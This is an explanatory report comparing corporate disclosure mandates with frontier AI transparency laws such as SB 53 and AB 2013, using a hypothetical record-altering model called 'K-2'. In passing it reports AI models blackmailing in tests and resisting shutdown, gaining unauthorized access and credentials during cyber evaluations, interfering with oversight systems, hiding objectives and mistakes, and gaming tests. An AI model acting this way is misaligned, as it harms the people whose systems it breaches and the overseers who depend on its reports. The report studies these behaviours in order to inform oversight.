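If K-2's maker never mentions the bookkeeping test, it is staying silent, like the first child. If it writes that K-2 "reported its work accurately in the large majority of cases", it comes close to telling a half-truth, like the second. To avoid this, a lawyer might advise the company to publish the 12% figure, but deleting the sentence would be easier and, under this rule, just as safe.

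Even after the ruling, the SEC can act against a company that leaves out required information, and people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the offering document omits required facts. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can likewise act if a transparency report has no summary of results. But a company can still omit a test that the law doesn't require it to report.

These cases have changed how lawyers write risk factors. Many companies now say they "have experienced, and may in the future experience" a problem. This wording avoids presenting an actual event as hypothetical, but nearly any company could use it.

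### Letters from the regulator

The SEC can object to vague text without waiting for a lawsuit. Its staff must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they send comment letters asking for clarification or changes. They may ask a company to delete a generic risk or to say whether something it describes as possible has already happened. The SEC later publishes the letters and the company's replies.

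*The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) examines how these letters affect companies that don't receive one. When the SEC had commented on the risk factors of an industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the same industry, other companies revised their risk factors more the following year. After a letter to the industry leader, their text also became more specific to the company. Brown, Tian and Tucker measured the wording, not whether it was true, so their study shows only that a letter can make text less generic.

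The remedy would suit frontier AI because there are so few large developers. If New York's DIGIT published a letter asking one of them which tests supported a sentence such as "did not cross any thresholds", the others would probably take note, whereas a private letter would improve only one report. Sending a letter would cost the state very little and, unlike a fine, wouldn't require proof that the report broke the law.

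### AI enters the risk factors

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. They most often cited legal and competitive risks, and many gave only generic descriptions or said little about how they were reducing the risks. Most of these companies use AI but don't develop it, so they may have had little specific to report.

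A frontier developer has much more to disclose. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially submitted a registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). No public version appears to have followed. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October. It amended the document on 2 November and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

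In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The IPO scholar Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). These companies have good reason to be thorough, because the 1995 safe harbor doesn't cover IPOs.

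### Blackmail in two documents

Anthropic has described its models' capacity for blackmail both to investors and in a system card. In the Claude Opus 4 card, it gave the scenario and the 84% rate. In the prospectus, according to Mills, it warned that AI models, including its own, have shown behavior resembling blackmail, such as attempts to resist being shut down. The prospectus passages that journalists quoted don't include a rate, the name of a test or the model involved.

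The wording was unclear enough for journalists to disagree about what it meant. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* said that the passage concerned advanced future systems and that Anthropic was not alleging Claude currently behaved this way. Mills thought it described behavior that had already occurred. A filing this long may contain both a warning and an admission, but an investor who noticed only the warning would think of blackmail as a hypothetical risk, more than a year after Anthropic had measured it. Anthropic could reasonably respond that its system card was public and that the blackmail took place in a fictional test. The card is still a much better source than the filing on what the model did.

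The prospectus is more informative about real events. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, and that the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said its investigation found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. After the Alphabet case, a lawyer would be nervous about saying that such events "could" happen when they already had.

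Some of this was already public. Anthropic had announced breaches of three organizations in July, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) described the incidents as previously undisclosed. The same article reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Investors care about specific facts like this because a delay can cost revenue. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to disclose the delay in a transparency report.

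Anthropic also made some unflattering general admissions. It told investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models inside and outside the company, and that models, including its own, had been involved in attempts to interfere with the systems used to evaluate or oversee them. It also said that as models get better at concealing their objectives, its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These statements would be more useful with numbers, but they help readers judge how far to trust the company's reassuring results.

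Critics were less impressed by how the filing treated the risk of human extinction. Before it came out, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would translate this risk into talk of regulation, reputation and liability. The prediction was only partly right. Anthropic wrote plainly that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But when it warned that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, the consequences it listed were safety incidents, regulatory intervention and reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company played down existential risk and mentioned it only briefly and in the passive voice. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but none of the quoted passages includes such an estimate.

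The extinction warning was the most quoted part of the filing, but Anthropic probably risked very little by including it. Amodei had been saying similar things for years, and a frightening warning in a prospectus helps protect the company that issues it. The month's delay and the stolen password are better evidence of candor.

The SEC may have influenced the final text. A draft that Reuters saw in September had about 80 pages of risk factors, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026), and Hindustan Times reports that the public version contained more risk disclosures. SEC staff review such drafts and send comments. They normally publish the correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, so outsiders may soon be able to see whether the SEC's comments prompted any of the additional detail.

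### Readers who can sue

Securities law lets investors sue over misleading disclosures, but SB 53's penalty clause gives no claim to a member of the public who relied on a misleading system card. Anyone who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a required fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If a concealed fault came to light and the shares fell 10% below that price, buyers would lose about $8.1 billion, roughly 8,000 times the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. Only California's attorney general can seek that fine.

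This difference makes it risky to expect SB 53 to repeat the improvement that Nelson and Pritchard found. Shareholders' lawyers look for misleading statements because they get paid when they win. The attorney general's office has many other laws to enforce and no financial stake in checking a virology test.

Investors and the public also need to know different things. A company must tell investors about risks to its business, and Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic said little about the risks to everybody else. K-2's rate of altered records might be immaterial to a company worth $1 trillion but matter a lot to someone whose accounts K-2 keeps. SB 53 comes closer to the public's concerns, but it covers harm to that person only if the harm is catastrophic.

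Anthropic's listing brings its safety promises under securities law. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei said the company would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Shareholders who lost money because of that statement could in principle sue if he knew it was false when he made it. That would be hard to prove, because he didn't say how long was necessary or who would decide. Going public has given Anthropic another reason to keep such promises vague.

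It also lets researchers measure how Anthropic's share price moves when the company publishes a system card, as Campbell and colleagues did with risk factors, and test whether unannounced changes to its safety framework predict trouble later. Share prices could help show how large the penalty for publishing bad news is, though they won't show how dangerous a model is to the public.

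## What happened when environmental and social reporting became compulsory?

Risk factors exist to inform investors, but many environmental and social reporting laws also aim to improve companies' conduct by exposing it. A law can improve reports without improving conduct, or the reverse. Suppose a law requires the maker of K-2 to publish how often the model hides its own mistakes. Publishing the 12% rate would improve the company's report, while retraining the model until the rate falls to 4% would improve its conduct. The company could publish 12% every year without changing the model, or fix the model quietly and keep publishing vague statements.

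A company's conduct gives indirect evidence about how candid its reports are, because companies seldom spend money to improve a published number unless they expect somebody to read it.

### Fuller reports and emptier ones

US companies' sustainability disclosures, which were largely voluntary, were common but often generic. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019) cites figures from a standard-setting body showing that 83% of SEC-registered companies disclosed something about sustainability in their filings, while about half gave fairly generic or boilerplate information. Companies were especially likely to leave out bad news. One study in the review found that a small set of energy and mining companies had not properly discussed 90% of significant negative events, such as major spills and conflicts with local residents.

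A legal duty doesn't fix this by itself. SEC rules already required companies to disclose certain penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency, but another study in the review found a non-compliance rate of 72%. Christensen and colleagues expect a broad reporting mandate to increase boilerplate, because reluctant companies can meet the rule's literal requirements without serving its purpose. Detailed standards would limit this, but the more detailed a standard is, the fewer kinds of company it fits. This trade-off matters much less for frontier AI, because a handful of developers sell similar products and one detailed standard could fit them all.

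*The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on mandates. It covers 17,680 companies in 65 countries from 2002 to 2020, a period when 38 of the countries began to require environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports. The study measured how easily the companies' shares traded by looking at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which dealers buy a share and the slightly higher price at which they sell it. This gap widens when traders suspect that others know something they don't. Spreads narrowed by 8.4% once a country required ESG disclosure, so a gap of 50 cents would have shrunk to about 46.

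Trading improved almost three times as much when a government imposed the reporting requirement as when a stock exchange did. It also improved around 50% more where companies had to comply fully than where they could instead explain why they hadn't. SB 53 is a government requirement, but its provision on outside evaluators works like a comply-or-explain rule if a developer can simply say that it uses none.

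Narrower spreads suggest that investors learned something, but they don't show that the reports were candid. In a July 2021 abstract of the same study, Krueger and colleagues wrote that mandates improved the availability and quality of ESG reports, especially among companies with low ESG performance, and that negative incidents became less likely. These claims bear more directly on candor, but the abstract of the version that a journal accepted in 2024 contains neither, so both deserve little weight.

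Julia Bingler and three co-authors measured vagueness directly in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024). They used a language model to find climate commitments in large companies' annual reports and classify them as specific or vague. A company scores high on their "cheap talk" index if most of its commitments are vague. Companies that supported voluntary disclosure initiatives tended to score higher, while those that investors had targeted for pressure on climate tended to score lower. Companies with higher scores also tended to have faster growth in emissions. These correlations provide little evidence about mandates, but they suggest that pointed questions from a particular reader reduce vagueness more than a general invitation to disclose.

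### Mine records that were already public

On 5 April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded in that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Section 1503 requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records, such as severe citations from inspectors, proposed penalties and deaths, in their quarterly and annual reports. Most of these companies must also tell investors within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order from an inspector. The act has no exemption for immaterial facts, so even Berkshire Hathaway, whose main business is not mining, has to report.

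The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had already been posting every mine's inspections, violations and injuries online since 2000. But few people visited the website, and many mines belonged to subsidiaries that were hard to trace to their parent companies.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at the non-reporting mines from the change at the reporting mines. To use invented figures, if citations fell by 15% at the reporting mines and by 4% at the others, the method would attribute roughly 11 percentage points of the fall to the reporting requirement. Anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment,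 would cancel out.

Citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the reporting mines relative to the others. The injury figures cover only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which are hard for a company to hide. Reporting mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. At a mine with 1,000 workers, a 13% reduction would prevent about two such injuries a year.

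The companies seem to have made their mines safer and not merely managed the published figures. Injuries fell, although the law dealt almost entirely with citations. Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, fell as well, which suggests that inspectors were not simply going easier on companies once severe citations had to appear in financial reports. Public anger after the disaster might have pushed listed companies harder than private ones, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine, and found that listed and private companies had responded alike.

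As safety improved at the reporting coal mines, output per hour of work fell by 7.1%, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The paper's abstract and a Chicago Booth summary of the research, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, both give 0.9% as the fall in productivity, which greatly understates it.

Investors' reactions may explain why facts that were already public had new effects after the law. Before it, share prices did not measurably react when the inspectorate posted an imminent danger order on its website. Afterward, they fell by an average of 0.7% over five trading days when a company announced such an order, and by about 2% after a company's first announcement. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. The share price evidence is somewhat weak because there were only 206 announcements and several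 results had borderline statistical significance. Executives also had to certify the reports every quarter, so some may have started to monitor safety records they had previously left to others.

A test result on page 60 of a 200-page system card is public but easy to overlook, much like the mine records in the study. If developers had to repeat their main results in a short, standard summary signed by an executive, they might change their conduct even though the summary would contain no new information.

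### Emissions in tonnes

Since October 2013, British law has required UK-incorporated listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. They must count direct emissions from their own fuel and facilities (Scope 1) and indirect emissions from the electricity and heat they buy (Scope 2). They convert each gas into its carbon dioxide equivalent and add the figures into one total. They must also report emissions relative to a measure of activity such as sales, so that a company can't present a drop in emissions as progress when it has only shrunk.

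Here, too, much of the information was already available. The EU's emissions trading system kept a public register of emissions from individual sites such as power plants and steel mills. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) traced those sites to their owners and compared UK companies with listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018. Accredited verifiers checked the register's figures the same way before and after the law, so the study didn't depend on what companies chose to say about themselves.

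Emissions from the UK companies fell by about 8% relative to those of the others. Their emissions relative to sales fell by 10%, and their gross margins did not change significantly. More than two-thirds of the UK companies had already volunteered information to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which had no binding standards. Compulsory, uniform reporting apparently had an effect even on companies that had been disclosing for years.

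Downar and colleagues estimated the reduction at 14–18% in a 2020 version of their study, and Jouvenot and Krueger found about 16% in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019). Jouvenot and Krueger relied on figures companies volunteered and on outside estimates, so the 8% from verified records seems the safest number.

It is still unclear why companies reduced their emissions. Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, reviewed the British studies and concluded that the reductions were significant and lasting but happened only once, probably because companies made the easiest savings first. He considers investor pressure, the discovery of cheap savings, and comparison with competitors plausible explanations, but found no strong evidence for any of them. The studies suggest, but do not prove, that the law caused the reductions. They also do not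 show any effect on Scope 3, the emissions of a company's suppliers and customers, which are usually the largest share and which the 2013 law did not cover.

### Statements about slavery and minerals

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The act suggests topics, such as training and checks on suppliers, but requires none of them. A company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but the act sets no fine.

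Christensen and colleagues' review cites a 2017 report by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an advocacy organization, that found widespread boilerplate in the resulting statements. An independent review for the British government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all.

A typical sentence might be "We have zero tolerance for modern slavery and expect our suppliers to share our values." Any retailer could publish that. A retailer that reported finding forced labor at three factories would stand out, and readers could not tell whether it had worse suppliers than its rivals or better inspectors. The mandate therefore does not remove the first-mover penalty, because a rival can obey the law without looking for forced labor at all.

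US companies faced a more demanding requirement on "conflict minerals". Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires them to investigate and report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbors, where the trade had helped fund armed groups. According to research that Christensen and colleagues cite, more than 1,300 companies had to report whether their products contained conflict minerals. About 80% could not, and only 1% could say with certainty that their products were free of them. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that peace and security in Congo had not improved with the rule.

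When four companies in five report that they "could not determine the origin," each risks little by saying so. The statement may be honest, but readers can't distinguish a company that searched hard from one that sent its suppliers a form letter. OpenAI was in a similar position when it admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. A duty to report a fact that nobody can yet measure will mostly produce admissions of ignorance, whatever the company's intentions.

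### Why the results differed

The two Dodd-Frank sections make a useful comparison because they come from the same law, have the same regulator and reach the same investors. They differ mainly in how companies got the facts they had to report. A mine owner could copy its citations from a government database, but an electronics company had to trace metal through a chain of suppliers it didn't control.

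| Mandate | Countable fact? | Shared metric? | Outside record? | Reader able to act? | Evidence on conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US mine safety | Yes, citations and deaths | Yes, set by the inspectorate | Yes, a federal database | Yes, investors could sell | Injuries down 13% |
| UK emissions | Yes, tonnes | Yes, carbon dioxide equivalent | Yes for large sites, the EU register | Probably investors and customers | Emissions down about 8% |
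| UK modern slavery | Rarely, mostly narrative | No | No | Barely, with so little to compare | No comparable measure |
| US conflict minerals | In principle, but often unknown | Partly, standard categories | No complete record of supply chains | Only if the company knew the answer | No improvement in Congo's security |

A shared metric also lets companies compare themselves with one another. Another study in Christensen and colleagues' review found that large industrial facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% when the United States required them to report those emissions. The study found signs that companies had acted after seeing how they ranked against their peers.

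The pattern is less clear than the table suggests. The two successful mandates have all four features, so the cases can't show which feature matters most. Researchers also need an outside record to detect better conduct. Section 54 may have led some companies to drop abusive suppliers, but without a reliable count of forced laborers, nobody could measure that effect as precisely as a fall in mining injuries.

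In 2008, China's two stock exchanges required some listed companies to report on a broad range of social and environmental topics. Wastewater and sulfur dioxide pollution then fell in the cities with more of these companies, and the companies became less profitable. A broad reporting duty can therefore change conduct, although researchers could show this only because somebody had measured the pollution.

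Even good numbers may not help readers who can't interpret them. Christensen and colleagues give the example of airline safety, where the United States gave a federal agency wide powers over airlines rather than requiring them to publish safety data and leaving passengers to choose, because passengers would struggle to judge such complex information. Someone choosing between two AI models has much the same trouble interpreting a virology score.

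Disclosure rules can also push harmful activity toward companies that don't have to report. After some jurisdictions required oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to foreign governments, investment shifted toward companies that had no such duty. Conduct may therefore improve among the companies that report without improving across the industry.

### Lowering the floor

Governments can also weaken disclosure requirements after companies have begun preparing for them. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, was meant to require roughly 50,000 companies to follow detailed reporting standards. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, which excludes most of the original 50,000.

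In the United States, the SEC proposed in 2022 to require many listed companies to report their emissions, and some to include Scope 3 emissions. Its final rule of March 2024 dropped Scope 3 and required other emissions figures only from larger companies that considered them material. The SEC suspended the rule a month later because of lawsuits, and in March 2025 it voted to stop defending it in court. Britain has been moving toward more mandatory reporting. Witney describes government consultations on new sustainability reporting standards and on requiring some companies to adopt climate transition plans.

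California's lawmakers lowered SB 53's minimum requirements before they passed it. Cutting them later would do a different kind of damage, because it would interrupt the record. The British emissions study needed ten years of figures measured in the same way. If a legislature repeals a reporting duty after three years, nobody can compare the early reports with later ones to check whether conduct improved. Companies that expect repeal also have less reason to build a good measuring system. The companies that the EU directive no longer covers will at least provide a useful test, because those that keep publishing full reports will show that they have reasons to disclose besides the law.

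### What an AI developer could count

Much of what SB 53 requires resembles a modern slavery statement. A developer must describe how it governs itself, responds to incidents and builds best practice into its framework, none of which can be measured in a common unit. "Our safety committee reviews all significant risks" is equivalent to a company's statement that it has zero tolerance for slavery. Even when a description is specific enough to enforce, readers can't use it to rank developers or see whether one has improved.

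A few AI disclosures are closer to a mine's safety record. A developer can report how many times a model gained unauthorized access to another organization's computers, as Anthropic did in its share prospectus, or how many outside evaluators tested a model before release and for how many days. The affected organizations and the evaluators have their own records, so a developer that gave false numbers would run a real risk of being caught.

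Test results fall in between. K-2's 12% rate is a number, but its maker designed the test, and a rival may use an easier one. A test is also easier to game than an injury count. The company could train K-2 on tasks similar to those in its bookkeeping test until the rate fell to 2%, while the model went on hiding mistakes in other kinds of work. Emissions reporting has a similar weakness, since a company can reduce its Scope 1 total by closing its own power plant and buying electricity from someone else. British companies must also report emissions from purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, so readers can at least see part of the shift. For AI, an outside evaluator could keep some of the test tasks secret and change them regularly.

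A count from real use, such as unauthorized actions per million hours of autonomous work, would be a better match for the mining figures. But such actions can be harder to notice than a miner's week-long absence, because a model that alters a record may leave no obvious trace. The developer that monitors most carefully could therefore report the worst figure.

Suppose K-2 takes 300 unauthorized actions per million hours and its maker detects 90% of them, while a rival's model takes 600 and the rival detects 30%. K-2's maker would report 270 and the rival 180, so the more dangerous model would look safer. A law that required only the count would put developers that monitor well at a disadvantage, just as section 54 gives retailers little reason to inspect their suppliers.

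Each developer could correct for this by planting 1,000 known violations in its models' activity logs and publishing the share that its monitors catch. Readers could then divide the reported count by that share to estimate the total number of violations, which would be 270 ÷ 0.9 = 300 for K-2 and 180 ÷ 0.3 = 600 for the rival. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones, and an outsider would need to choose them, since a developer could otherwise choose violations its monitors were sure to catch.

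## What have AI developers published since the laws took effect?

The two developers that already disclosed the most about severe risks have continued to publish unwelcome findings since SB 53 took effect. OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability had worried the company in August, had become harder to monitor. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5.

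Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers scan that text for signs of misbehavior. If K-2, the invented model that hides its own mistakes, wrote "I'll change the March entry so nobody notices", a monitor could stop it before it touched the accounts. OpenAI gave customers a reason to worry when it admitted that this safeguard had become less reliable. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, because developers usually keep the full reasoning private. Some experts had little faith in the safeguard anyway. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, called it "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method".

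Anthropic's change of rating shows why disclosures need to be compared with their previous editions. Opus 5.5 is rated "low" risk, and only readers who also see the previous rating learn that Anthropic considers the newer model riskier. The labels don't show how much riskier, since the same change could describe a risk that doubled or one that rose tenfold. Any rival could also call its own risk "low". The 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 was far more specific, but it came from a single test. Rating misalignment risk requires a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, so an exact figure might have been misleadingly precise.

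SB 53 would probably have let both companies publish less, since it requires only a summary of results. The law has more clearly affected whether and when a report appears. Developers must now publish the required information by the day they release a new frontier model. Unless that information was available elsewhere by then, a developer would now break California law by releasing such a model without a system card, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, or by publishing the card weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

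Publishing an alarming finding can also advertise a model. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, at a cost that could be under $50 per run. The report was specific and frightening, but potential customers could also read it as evidence that Anthropic had built an extraordinarily capable model. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, within days of its release in June. The Future of Life Institute, which recounts both events, does not claim that the report led to the order. Other developers might still conclude that publishing such results invites government attention.

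### Google, Meta and xAI

A better test of the candor view is whether developers that used to disclose less now publish specific findings against their own interest. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers assessed evidence available up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. Their remarks suggest limited progress at two of three such developers and a decline at the third.

Google DeepMind extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Its model cards still reported test results in slightly less detail than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework once defined a threshold for AI research partly as a doubling of the pace of progress, but Zhu found that a later version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google nevertheless announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

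Meta made the clearest improvement. It ran more internal tests, brought in more outside testers and published a fuller framework, in which Zhu counted 57 new commitments. But the reviewers noted that Meta had not tested for manipulation and had left its thresholds "undisclosed". SB 53 requires Meta to describe its approach to thresholds but may not require it to publish the thresholds themselves.

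xAI went backwards. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in its risk assessments, including no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. They also criticized its weak elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out everything a model can do. A developer that barely tries may report a reassuring score that is accurate but means little. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began.

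xAI may have broken SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying its framework. Zhu counted 44 material changes to xAI's framework between December 2025 and June 2026, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no published account of the revision. Zhu applies "material" to changes in individual commitments, whereas the act applies the word to the framework as a whole and does not define it. But it is hard to see how 44 such changes could leave the whole framework materially the same.

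| Developer | In 2025 | In 2026 | A weakness in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Published an 84% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 | Raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" | The rating is a label without a number |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 without a system card | Said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor | Outside tests finished after broad internal use |
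| Google | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks late | Extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Less detail in its model cards than Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Meta | Lost 29 points in the transparency index | Ran more tests and published a fuller framework | Undisclosed thresholds and no manipulation tests |
| xAI | Released a coding model in violation of its own policy | Revised its framework without publishing an account | No results on AI research ability |

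OpenAI itself disclosed the weakness in its row, telling the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company in the index explained how its outside testing related to internal use. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose this publicly, and OpenAI did so because the institute, a nonprofit, asked.

Several developers went beyond the law in another way. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint report on the risks of using such models inside the company. xAI was not among them.

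None of the companies in the index had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers assessed. In such a trial, researchers compare novices who attempt a dangerous task with the model's help to novices who attempt it without. Biological weapons are among the first subjects on which a common rule should encourage candor, yet developers have not produced one of the most informative results they could disclose about these weapons.

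### Three sets of outside scores

The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* came out in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for the law but no evidence of its effects. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. It records that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports on their own practices, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic was among those that didn't, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

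Even Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. If the answers to a virology test were in K-2's training data, a high score on that test would be weak evidence that it could answer new questions.

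Even full compliance with SB 53 would hardly raise these scores. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, and many others concern how people use it. The act covers little of either. A flat score in the next edition would therefore not prove that SB 53 had failed, and a large rise would probably have some other cause.

The Future of Life Institute's index overlaps more with SB 53. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. These grades also reflect how a company responds to proposed regulation and which voluntary pledges it has signed, so a company could improve its grade without publishing another test result.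 The institute acknowledges that when a company discloses little, it is hard to tell whether its safety practices are poor or just poorly described.

The third set of scores covers how developers disclose changes to models that are already in use. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, assessed nine developers on 29 questions. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points. Of the other four developers compared here, Anthropic scored 20, Google 18, xAI 15 and Meta 8. One researcher did the scoring and another checked whether the evidence supported it.

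Several of the findings correspond closely to this report's tests of candor. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, and six compared the safety of one version with another. But none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their questions was the one described in the safety documents.

A developer can change a model's behavior without retraining it, for example by editing its hidden instructions or the filters that screen its answers. K-2's maker could publish the 12% rate at release, then change K-2's instructions and raise the rate to 20%. The published figure would have been accurate at release but would no longer describe what customers were using. The maker would have to publish a new report only if it judged the change substantial. Such changes can be hard to follow. Abraham and Bucknall give the real example of DeepSeek, which kept the name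 "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions of the underlying model.

Customers could try to detect such changes by running their own tests, but six of the nine developers had terms of service that might discourage testing by restricting benchmarking or prohibiting competitive uses.

### Frameworks before and after January 2026

Zhu's study of safety frameworks comes closest to a before-and-after test of SB 53, which requires developers to justify modifications to their frameworks. By Zhu's strict standard, developers left 60% of material changes unannounced in revisions published before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% in later revisions.

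This is weak evidence that the law made things worse, and Zhu does not claim that it did. The first figure comes from three revisions and the second from five, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's share of unannounced changes rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The later group also includes Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver, for which there is no earlier revision to compare.

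SB 53 does not require developers to list their changes, which may limit how much they disclose. Zhu found that longer accounts revealed few additional changes, while accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced. Both patterns are tentative because they come from only eight revisions, but they suggest that a law requiring a list of changes would achieve more than one requiring reasons.

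Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, includes an itemized list of changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, even though leaving them online would have cost almost nothing. Readers therefore can't check whether the list is complete.

### What the models learned from

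A second California disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), applies to many of the same companies. It took effect on the same day as SB 53 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law covers systems available to Californians that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the topics the summary must cover include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, any copyrighted or personal material in them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

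*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first statements. OpenAI wrote that it used "a variety of data sources, including publicly available data", along with data from partners, users, human trainers and synthetic sources. Nearly any large developer could publish that sentence, since it gives no amounts, names no dataset and reveals nothing surprising.

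Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, including Search, YouTube and Gemini. It wrote that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Google presumably knows whether it has trained on any copyrighted books or articles, so the word "may" resembles the hypothetical warnings that got its parent company, Alphabet, into trouble with shareholders. Google stated more directly that some of the datasets include personal information.

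Anthropic's statement was the most detailed of the three. In it, the company tried to address every topic in the law and gave some information about how it acquired and processed its data. But Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the statements was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

These companies know how to write precisely. OpenAI can report in a system card that a model completed 80% of simulated network attacks, but it describes the model's training data in phrases that could apply to any rival's. The difference probably depends more on how much each kind of disclosure could hurt the company than on how open the company is in general.

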